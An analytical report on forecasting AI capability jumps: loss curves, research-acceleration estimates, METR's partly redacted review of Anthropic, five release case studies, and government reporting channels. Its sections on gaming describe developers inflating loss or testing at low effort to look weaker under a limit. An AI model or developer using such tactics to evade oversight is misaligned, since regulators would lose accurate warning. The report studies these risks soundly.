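The break's usefulness for forecasting depends on its cause. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. A released OpenAI model would enter that range around April 2027 if loss kept falling at the new pace, but not until 2029 if it returned to the old pace.

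gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a reason to expect at least some slowing. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used computing power that had been waiting for them. gw does not claim that this is certainly true but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. A backlog can be used up only once.

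Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, is a partial check. If AI systems or a widely known method were speeding up pretraining everywhere, Anthropic's losses should also have departed from their trend.

| Claude model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
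| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased models | August, September, November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downward in 2026, but the figures support this less clearly than OpenAI's do. Loss fell by 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, and at almost the same rate, 0.022 a year, between Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If the latest unreleased model is the end point instead, the rate since April is 0.043 a year, about double.

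Even that doubling may be partly an effect of the dates. The public models seem to be plotted at their release dates, and the unreleased ones at the time Anthropic had them. If the public models were also ready two or three months before release, the last part of the curve looks steeper than it was. Assuming a three-month delay, the recent pace is 0.030 a year. Anthropic's losses have therefore probably sped up, but by much less than a factor of seven, which fits gw's view that OpenAI's break is due in good part to OpenAI's own history.

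The loss levels on the two curves are not comparable. Anthropic's best loss is less than a third of OpenAI's, but Anthropic did not test on OpenAI's private code, and some texts are much easier to predict than others.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan published his curve partly to argue that loss should not become the basis for a limit. His main objection is that it is measured before reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem well:

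| Model | Loss | Score on AECI | Score on Epoch AI's public index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

Based on loss alone, a forecaster would have expected GPT-4.5 to be the strongest of the four models, but o3, which OpenAI released seven weeks later, scored about ten points higher. Regulators who banned models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. The choice of index makes little difference, since Epoch AI ranks the four in the same order as Anthropic does. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also compares GPT-4o with o3 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

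Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released 33 months apart. Epoch AI's index rose by 27 points between the same two models. Anyone who tracked only loss would have missed the whole acceleration of 2024, the largest change in the pace of progress recorded on public benchmarks.

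In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. Loss began to fall seven times faster, while the best score on Epoch AI's index rose about 20 points in the year to November, compared with 16.6 the year before. METR offered a possible reason in a research note of 5 December, which it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the note suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output. A reasoning model can write thousands of words before it answers a benchmark question, but it can't do this when its loss is measured, and Pachocki confirms that written reasoning does not reduce loss. An older model may therefore make up for a weaker base by reasoning at length, so a better base adds less to its successor's score than the loss would suggest.

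Loss still contains information that benchmark scores lack. Pachocki notes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports the most visible of these results, a large batch of proofs written by an unreleased model. But Pachocki made the connection only afterwards, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A loss of 0.70 may well be important, but no one can currently tell a ministry whether a model that reaches it will be better at proofs, at break-ins or at both.

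### Tokenizers, test texts and gaming

A model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and different tokenizers cut the same text differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 950, the average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.95. That difference of nearly 0.05 is more than two years of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

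The change came too early to explain a break in 2026, but the test text might explain it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but grants that OpenAI admits to having used only a small amount of held-out text. A small sample is less of a problem when every model predicts the same text, because an unusually hard passage affects them all. The content of the sample matters more. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the proportion of code in their training data. If a developer trained its newer models on more code, their loss on a code test would fall faster than their general ability improved. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose, mathematics and public code.

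Deliberate distortion is easy too. Kaplan lists ways to make a loss look worse without harming the final product:

- Developers normally shrink the size of a model's updates towards the end of pretraining, which sharpens its predictions. They could do less of this.
- They could add other training objectives, or train the model by a method that doesn't aim at predicting the next token.
- They could let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text.

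Customers never see the loss, so a worse one doesn't hurt the developer. But a company that wanted to look weaker on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie.

A developer has a motive to do any of this only if it benefits from a high loss, for example by getting permission to continue under a limit. OpenAI's November figures were voluntary and were not tied to a limit, so its incentive, if anything, was to look strong. That makes the curves of 2026 more trustworthy than the same curves would be once regulators relied on them. Kaplan expects that under a limit developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models. He thinks they might also move ordinary text prediction into that later stage, so the loss measured before reinforcement learning would no longer reflect it. His company had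 already said it preferred capability tests, so it had an interest in this argument, but the argument applies to any indicator measured at one stage of a process the developer can rearrange.

### How much of the research AI does

If AI systems are doing more of the work of building their successors, that is evidence about future models, whereas loss and internal benchmarks measure existing ones. It could be the earliest warning available from a developer's own data.

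Surveying staff is a simple but unreliable way to measure a model's ability to automate research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey that Anthropic's February risk report used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the survey was weak evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people judge such things badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. METR asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

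OpenAI has published a firmer measure, its agents' success rate on real work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year.

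These figures are the most detailed in this family because they distinguish one kind of task from another. They are also open to a bias that is hard to remove, because researchers choose which tasks to give an agent. As the agent improves, they will probably give it harder tasks, so the success rate can understate the improvement. If researchers learn to avoid the tasks at which it fails, the rate overstates the improvement. The same data can also support opposite conclusions. The success rate for tasks of a few hours doubled in seven months, but Naam found that the length of task agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on benchmarks had implied.

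A third kind of measurement is how a developer divides its compute, which Anthropic proposed in September 2026 that developers publish. Anthropic's own fleet was some 1.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If it reported moving a tenth of that to a single pretraining run, the formula from the section on computing power would give 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP after 90 days, several times what most of its 2026 models took. The report would come before the model had a training loss or a benchmark score. A rising share for experiments would be a vaguer but longer-range sign that the company expected to find better methods.

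### METR at Anthropic

The most thorough outside examination of such data is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of Claude.

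METR found that Anthropic's best AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. METR's overall estimate was a speed-up of about two times on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

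Including unreleased models raises this estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems). He argues that the public models alone could show a single step up with the Mythos models and no lasting change of pace, but that this reading fails when the unreleased models are included. dprkay accepts that there was more than a step but finds that a step followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. As with loss, the result also depends on whether METR dated public and unreleased models in the same way.

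The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, Tadepalli calculated a share of less than half, and nostalgebraist suspects a late gain from reinforcement learning. A gain from reinforcement learning should level off, as OpenAI's did after 2024, but if the speed-up came from AI systems doing research, each better model should speed up the next.

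The public cannot read the most direct evidence on this question. Anthropic let METR see data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, benchmark scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. It then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from speeding up its rivals. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it had secured the right to say which findings relied on redacted material, which it did in a table.

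Mowshowitz takes this to mean that METR's real case is stronger than the published one. That may be so, but METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. A government relying on the public version would know what METR concluded but could not test whether another analyst would have reached the same conclusion.

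### Early, specific and hard to check

| Measurement | Lead time | Resolution | Cheapest distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute allocation | Before or during pretraining | Company and size of run | Splitting a run between categories |
| Pretraining loss | From the end of pretraining, so longer than the period of internal use | Company and rough strength before reinforcement learning | A different test text or a less finished pretraining run |
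| Scores of unreleased models | Two to four months in 2026 | Company, skill and size of gain | Testing at low effort, or leaving out a model |
| Success on internal tasks | Continuous; also points to later models | Company and type of task | Choosing the tasks |
| Speed-up of research | Possibly a year or more | Company and pace, no particular skill | Choosing the definition and the baseline |

All five measurements come before any public benchmark score for the same model, and most are more specific than evidence from satellites or company accounts. They also all come from the organisation with the most to gain or lose from them. So far, developers have published them when it suited them, choosing which models and dates to cover. Google has released some figures on its agents' work but no comparable loss curve.

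Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a published figure can differ from the internal one without being false. The public version said that AI had made the company's research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

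The figure of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in its share-offering document that it had met the threshold, citing the models it expected to build and its overall pace. If the mid-July models had already crossed it, a government relying on the company's public statements would have found out almost four months late.

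Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can run their own tests to check its earlier internal scores. The close match between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's models suggests that internal scores can be accurate. A developer that inflated or hid its results would risk exposure within months. Outsiders cannot check the scores of unreleased models, such as the three on Anthropic's chart. They also cannot measure the loss of a closed model, since the company sells only the version that has been through reinforcement learning.

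## What each indicator showed before five model releases

Indicators are easiest to compare when they all precede the same event. Five releases allow this comparison: OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1; DeepSeek's R1, built on its V3 model; xAI's Grok 3; OpenAI's GPT-4.5; and Claude Fable 5, which made Anthropic's Mythos generation available to everyone.

Only o1 and Fable 5 were capability jumps. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the full version of o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, about nine points above the old trend. The next three models scored lower, with R1 at 139.3, Grok 3 at 138.7 and GPT-4.5 at 137.2. Analysts disagree about whether the Mythos generation was a single step up or the start of a faster trend, but either would count as a jump.

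For each indicator, the table gives the earliest public sign that an attentive outsider could have linked to the company's next models. The number in brackets is the lead time in months.

| Model and release date | Compute | Money | People and papers | Benchmarks | Leaks and statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 Sept 2024 | None | Funding talks, Aug 2024 (0.5) | Noam Brown joins OpenAI, July 2023 (14) | None before release (0) | Press report on Q*, Nov 2023 (10) |
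| DeepSeek-R1, 20 Jan 2025 | Press report of 10,000 chips, May 2023 (20) | Very low price for V2, May 2024 (8) | Paper on a reinforcement learning method, Feb 2024 (11) | Scores of R1-Lite-Preview, Nov 2024 (2) | None known |
| Grok 3, 17 Feb 2025 | Plan for 100,000 chips, May 2024 (9) | $6 billion round, May 2024 (9) | Founding team, July 2023 (19) | Scores of Grok-2, Aug 2024 (6) | Elon Musk gives chips and date, July 2024 (8) |
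| GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 | Microsoft's "whale" slide, May 2024 (9) | Funding talks, Aug 2024 (6) | Three leaders resign, Sept 2024 (5) | None before release (0) | OpenAI announces training, May 2024 (9) |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Amazon cluster announced, Dec 2024 (18) | $13 billion round, Sept 2025 (9) | None found | Scores of Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 (4) | Leaked draft announcement, Mar 2026 (2.5) |

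### o1: leaks without a physical trace

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, Reuters reported on a secret project called Q*. According to *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023), several researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery. The new model could reportedly solve certain math problems at a grade-school level when given vast computing resources. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the claims.

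The story identified the right company and the right skill ten months early. It did not indicate how large the gain would be, since GPT-4 could already solve most school arithmetic problems. By July 2024 the warning looked mistaken. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) noted that eight months had passed and OpenAI's latest product was GPT-4o, which mainly improved the handling of images and sound. Q* would have counted as a false alarm in a test that allowed six months between a signal and a jump, but as a success in one that allowed twelve.

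A second leak that month was much more specific. *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'* (Tong and Paul, 2024) reported that Q* had been renamed Strawberry and that it was a way of processing a model after pretraining. One source compared it to a published Stanford method in which a model improves by creating its own training data. Two others had seen demonstrations of Q* answering science and mathematics questions that no commercial model could. Reuters could not establish how close the release was, but it came two months later. The leaked plan also included models that would browse the web on their own to do "deep research", and OpenAI launched a product with that name in February 2025.

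In a third report, *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business*, Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati wrote that researchers hoped to launch Strawberry as soon as that autumn. By the end of August, a reader of the technology press could have known the company, the skill, the general method and the season.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have known the size of o1's gain before the company published it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on a difficult American school mathematics competition and o1 solved 74 per cent. The version released that day, o1-preview, solved about 45 per cent. Customers got the full o1 in December, almost three months after OpenAI published its scores in September.

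Compute data gave no warning of o1 because its new training needed little extra compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that this training probably added less than 20 per cent to the compute used. A separate Epoch AI estimate put it at 1 to 30 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimated at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the 10 per cent utilisation typical of reinforcement learning, the new training would have occupied between 70 and 10,000 H100s for three months. OpenAI had several times 10,000 H100s, and satellite images could not have shown what it was using them for.

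The funding talks of August 2024 were a poor indicator for a different reason. GZERO Media (2024) quoted Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, who thought OpenAI had timed the release to support its bid for a valuation of about $150 billion. If he was right, the model helped to bring in the money, and an analyst who treated the talks as a sign of the model reversed cause and effect.

### DeepSeek: what was known of its chips and costs

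DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their export in October 2022. The Chinese outlet 36Kr reported this in May 2023 and said only a handful of Chinese companies had so many. The A100 is the predecessor of the H100 and about a third as fast, so these chips were equivalent to some 3,200 H100s. A careful analyst could have put DeepSeek on a list of companies to watch twenty months before R1, but would have had no reason to expect it to come close to OpenAI based on the chips.

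DeepSeek did not use those chips for V3. In the paper it published with the model on 26 December 2024, it reported training on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The run took just under two months:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

The $2 was an assumed rental price, because DeepSeek owned the chips. DeepSeek also said the total excluded its earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data.

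The run was small by the standards of the time. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula from the section on computing power, that makes

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or between a third and a fifteenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. A cluster of 2,048 such chips draws about 3 MW with its supporting equipment. Epoch AI's analysts say they easily overlook sites thirty times that size.

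R1 needed even less. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* gives Epoch AI's estimate that R1's reasoning training took 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. In September 2025 DeepSeek published its own figure of $294,000, which again excluded the cost of training V3, the base model. Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times too high, but it correctly showed that the cost was trivial for a company of DeepSeek's size.

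Denain and Wu's figures suggest that the $5.6 million, which many readers took as the price of catching up with OpenAI, covered only part of the research behind V3. If final training runs took between 10 and 23 per cent of DeepSeek's research compute, as they did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, that research cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. SemiAnalysis estimated at the end of January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and had access to about 50,000 H100-generation chips, most of them weakened versions for the Chinese market. On that estimate, V3's training used 4 per cent of those chips. DeepSeek has not confirmed the estimate, which appeared after R1's release.

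V3's paper was published on 26 December, but investors didn't react to the costs until a month later. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day on 27 January, after R1 had made DeepSeek famous.

The best warning came from DeepSeek itself. On 20 November 2024 it released R1-Lite-Preview on its website and reported scores on two mathematics benchmarks that matched o1-preview's. Observers could therefore tell two months ahead which company would improve, at what skill and by roughly how much, and anyone could test the claim by asking the model questions. Epoch AI notes in a footnote that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early version of R1, so it had a working reasoning model before V3 was finished.

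The other signs were vaguer. In May 2024 DeepSeek priced its V2 model so low that Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance cut their own prices within weeks. Outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek could run the model very cheaply or was willing to lose money. The February 2024 paper that introduced R1's training method was more informative, but only to specialists.

R1 scored more than eight points higher on Epoch AI's index than Microsoft's Phi-4, which at 130.8 had been the best model people could download and modify before V3. R1 did not advance the frontier, but a government worried about who could obtain a capability would have cared more about this gain among downloadable models than about the overall record.

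### Grok 3: a cluster that everyone could see

xAI gave outsiders unusually clear notice of Grok 3. In May 2024 the press reported that its owner, Elon Musk, had told investors he wanted a computer with 100,000 chips running by autumn 2025. On 1 July he wrote on X that Grok 3 would be released at the end of the year, after training on 100,000 H100s. The chips were running by September 2024, a year ahead of the plan, and xAI released the model on 17 February 2025, seven weeks later than Musk had said.

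Musk's statements about the present were less reliable than those about the future. On 22 July 2024 he announced that training had started in Memphis "with 100k liquid-cooled H100s". According to Epoch AI's data, the site had the equivalent of only 25,000 H100s on 11 August and 100,000 on 2 September. Anyone who believed the announcement would have overestimated the working cluster about fourfold, though only for a few weeks.

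From September, an analyst could have calculated that 90 days on the full cluster would provide 2.7 to 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for one of the largest training runs in the world. That would have been a reasonable forecast of the run's size but a poor one of Grok 3's rank. Grok 3 scored eight points more than Grok-2 but 3.5 points less than o1, which OpenAI had probably trained with a small fraction of the compute.

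The score of 138.7 is for the version that xAI sold to developers in April 2025, which answered without reasoning first. It was the highest score for a non-reasoning model on the index at the time, but its 1.5-point lead over GPT-4.5 is well within the margin of error. The gain from the cluster was therefore roughly what scaling laws predict, at a time when the leading developers had found a cheaper way to improve. Compute alone may not explain even this result. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* suggests, based on the model's strong results on a 2025 mathematics competition, that xAI had trained it on the outputs of reasoning models.

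xAI raised $6 billion in the same week that its plan for the cluster became public, partly to pay for the cluster, so the funding added little evidence beyond the plan itself. The company's founding team, announced in July 2023, came largely from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading laboratories. This showed that xAI could compete, but not when it would do so.

Before Grok 3's release, Chatbot Arena users rated an early version under the name "chocolate" without knowing what it was. The site revealed who had built it only at the launch, so the ratings would have shown a few weeks ahead that some company had a stronger model, but not which company.

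### GPT-4.5: the false alarm

On 21 May 2024 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, compared the computer that had trained GPT-3 to a shark, the one for GPT-4 to an orca, and the newest one to a whale. A week later OpenAI (2024) said it had "recently begun training its next frontier model" and expected it to reach "the next level of capabilities". Together the two statements disclosed the developer, roughly how big the computer was and roughly when training had started, nine months before the release.

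Epoch AI later reconstructed the run from satellite images of Microsoft's site at Goodyear, Arizona, and other evidence. It estimated that OpenAI had used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. At rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, that much compute would cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Both figures may be too low if the estimate covers only Goodyear. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company trained the model across several clusters because no single one had enough compute.

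The first evidence that the result would disappoint came on 9 November 2024, when The Information reported leaked details of tests of the model, then code-named Orion. According to TechCrunch's summary, *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), employees found that Orion improved on OpenAI's existing models by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might not be reliably better at coding. The report identified the company, the skills and roughly the size of the gain almost four months before the release.

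The leak proved accurate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet", but Kahn's *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (2025) reported the same day that it already lagged behind competitors. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* recounts that the first version of OpenAI's safety document for the model said it was not a frontier model, a line OpenAI later deleted. The Interconnects writer had expected the benefits of a larger training run to be obvious but found them hard to notice. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

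The big training run was a false signal of a jump in capability. GPT-4.5 scored 137.2, with an interval from 131.4 to 139.3. That was seven points more than the GPT-4o of November 2024, but close to the score of about 135 that the pre-2024 trend would have given the best model by February 2025. More compute was still improving scores, but another method had raised the record to 142.3.

The two OpenAI cases also overlap, which makes them awkward to score. OpenAI was training GPT-4.5 the same summer it finished o1. Someone who saw the construction in Arizona in May 2024 and predicted that OpenAI would release a much stronger model within a year would have been right, but because of o1, which owed little to the Arizona site. The compute signal was therefore correct if scored by company, but if scored by model it was a false alarm for GPT-4.5 and a miss for o1.

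The Orion leak misled some readers in the opposite direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* concluded that language model development seemed to have hit a ceiling. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* supported the worry by correctly observing that Google and Anthropic had updated their small and medium-sized models that year but not their largest ones. About five weeks later, the full o1 raised the record on Epoch AI's index by six points. The reports were right about large pretraining runs, but AI progress as a whole had not hit a ceiling.

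Departures were no easier to interpret. On 25 September 2024 OpenAI's chief technology officer, its chief research officer and a vice-president of research all resigned. In light of GPT-4.5, the resignations look like a response to a big project going badly. But they also came thirteen days after OpenAI released o1-preview and less than three months before it released the full version.

### Mythos and Fable: what outsiders could see in the winter of 2025–26

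Anthropic's largest site, which Amazon built at New Carlisle, Indiana, was easy to follow. According to Epoch AI, it had no working capacity on 10 May 2025 and 300,000 H100 equivalents on 23 June, which made it the largest AI data centre in the world. It was the largest again in December, with 470,000, and had 690,000 by 23 March 2026.

Such sites led to two kinds of forecast, the first about a particular developer. When Amazon and Anthropic announced the cluster in December 2024, Anthropic said it would have more than five times the computing power used to train its current models. One outside forecaster estimated that the cluster would equal about 250,000 H100s and that Anthropic's models of mid to late 2025 would take between 5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The estimate of the cluster's size was good, since 300,000 were running by June. Kaplan has since disclosed that most new Claude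 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP even in 2026, so the training estimate was too high.

The second kind concerned the industry. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass one gigawatt by July 2026, beginning with New Carlisle in January. Other forecasters inferred from the gigawatt sites that training runs would keep growing and that the effects would show in models released through 2027. Epoch AI had already predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. These forecasts gave reason to expect that models would improve in 2026, but they could not have singled out Anthropic, because the five sites also served OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

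Anthropic may not have needed New Carlisle to train Mythos. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days would have used 4 to 8 per cent of the site's capacity in December 2025. If Mythos took five times as much compute, the share would have been 20 to 40 per cent. Anthropic has not published how much compute it used.

Investment was as visible as data center construction, but it gave no more specific an indication of the next model's capability. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, agreed in October to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, and committed in November to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Most of the capacity in the last two deals was due during 2026, too late to contribute much to a model that Anthropic had finished training by March.

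Benchmarks gave the first hint about skills. In February 2026 METR published its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which surprised forecasters. Anthropic found that the model could discover unknown security flaws in software already in use. In the same week GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model that the company rated "high capability" for cybersecurity. A ministry that took these results seriously had four months to prepare for a model that was even better at breaking into computers.

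The leak came on 26 March. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. One was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, in which Anthropic wrote that training was complete and that the model got "dramatically higher scores" than Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The draft also described a new tier of models, larger and more expensive than any Anthropic had sold, and warned of a coming wave of models that would find and exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. When asked about the draft, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and called it "a step change".

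In most respects this was the best warning in the five cases. It identified the company and three skills, its source confirmed it within hours, and nobody had an obvious motive to fake it. But it contained no scores, compute figure or release date. Selected customers were already using the model, and the general public had access to Fable 5 two and a half months later. The warning also depended on a mistake. Anthropic's publishing software made new files public unless someone changed a setting. The company blamed human error and removed public access to the files the same day.

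### Why five cases cannot settle the matter

These releases were chosen because they are famous, and famous releases are unlikely to be typical. Four of them fall within six months, and two come from the same company. The signs were also chosen with hindsight. Noam Brown's move to OpenAI is in the table because of what OpenAI released afterwards, and Q* is there because it turned out to be real. Many people expected OpenAI to release GPT-5 as early as November 2023, according to Epoch AI, and a list of similar mistaken expectations would be long.

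The compute indicators were also harder to use at the time than the table suggests. Epoch AI launched its data centre database and its capabilities index in the autumn of 2025, after the first four releases. In 2024, analysts would have had to count data centres' cooling units themselves.

A compute sign preceded one of the two jumps and all three of the other releases, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5, as though large data centres made a jump less likely. This absurd result arises because the sample has no quiet periods, in which a developer released nothing remarkable. The leading developers are nearly always building something, so the useful question is how often they build on this scale without a jump following.

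Epoch AI's two datasets allow a rough check on more cases. Between September 2024 and October 2025 OpenAI set a new record on the capabilities index six times, but no site it used was the world's largest until 14 October 2025. xAI had the largest site from September 2024 to June 2025 but had not led the index by the end of 2025. Google had the largest site in August 2024 and took the lead on the index eight months later, but kept it for only a week. Over that period, having the largest site did not help to predict who would have the best model. The check is limited because the data centre database is far from complete and developers can train across several sites.

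For a fair test, the testers would need to fix in advance the indicators, the threshold at which each one counts as a signal, the index used to measure jumps, and the time allowed between a signal and a jump. Without a time limit, Q* could be counted either way. They would also have to decide whether to predict jumps by company or by model. Otherwise, GPT-4.5 and o1 would again produce contradictory scores.

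A fair test of the indicators would cover every period for every leading developer, including uneventful ones. For rumours, someone who does not know what happened next would collect all press reports about unreleased models, including those that came to nothing, and grade how specific each one was. The test would also have to use data as they stood at the time, because Epoch AI has revised both its index and its estimates of individual sites.

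Even then the sample would be small. Five developers followed for three years give 60 quarterly observations. Suppose that six of them end in a jump, and that an indicator signals before four of these jumps and in 18 of the 54 quiet quarters. Its likelihood ratio is 2. If it had missed two of those four jumps, the ratio would be 1 and the indicator would be worthless. Testers could get more evidence from the same period by predicting how many points each new model gains on the index, because every release would then count, not only the rare jumps. They could also publish their forecasts before each release, which would remove hindsight, though a useful record would take several years to build.

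## What governments can see by law and by agreement

Unlike other outsiders, governments can order developers to report what they are building. The European Union and California already do this, and the United States and Britain have agreements with developers to test models before release. The table lists the main channels in use, starting with the earliest.

| Channel | What the government learns | Time before release | Who checks it | What escapes |
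|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection requests | Site, owner, power wanted | One year or more | Utilities, which study each request | Who will use the site; sites that generate their own power |
| Export licences for chips | Foreign buyer, number of chips, stated use | Half a year or more | Officials, who inspect some buyers | Smuggled and rented chips |
| EU notification | Developer, FLOP of the training run | About half a year | The Commission, since August 2026 | Runs below 10²⁵ FLOP; perhaps models that nobody sells |
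| California's internal-use summaries | Developer's view of catastrophic risks | None to four months | Nobody routinely | Models below 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Testing by government institutes | Skills and size of the gain | Days to weeks | The institute, which runs the tests | Developers that don't volunteer |

### The European duty to notify

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that developers should estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run begins, which they can do because they have to set aside the chips in advance. If pretraining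 takes three months and the company then holds the model for two to four months before release, the Commission learns of it about half a year before release.

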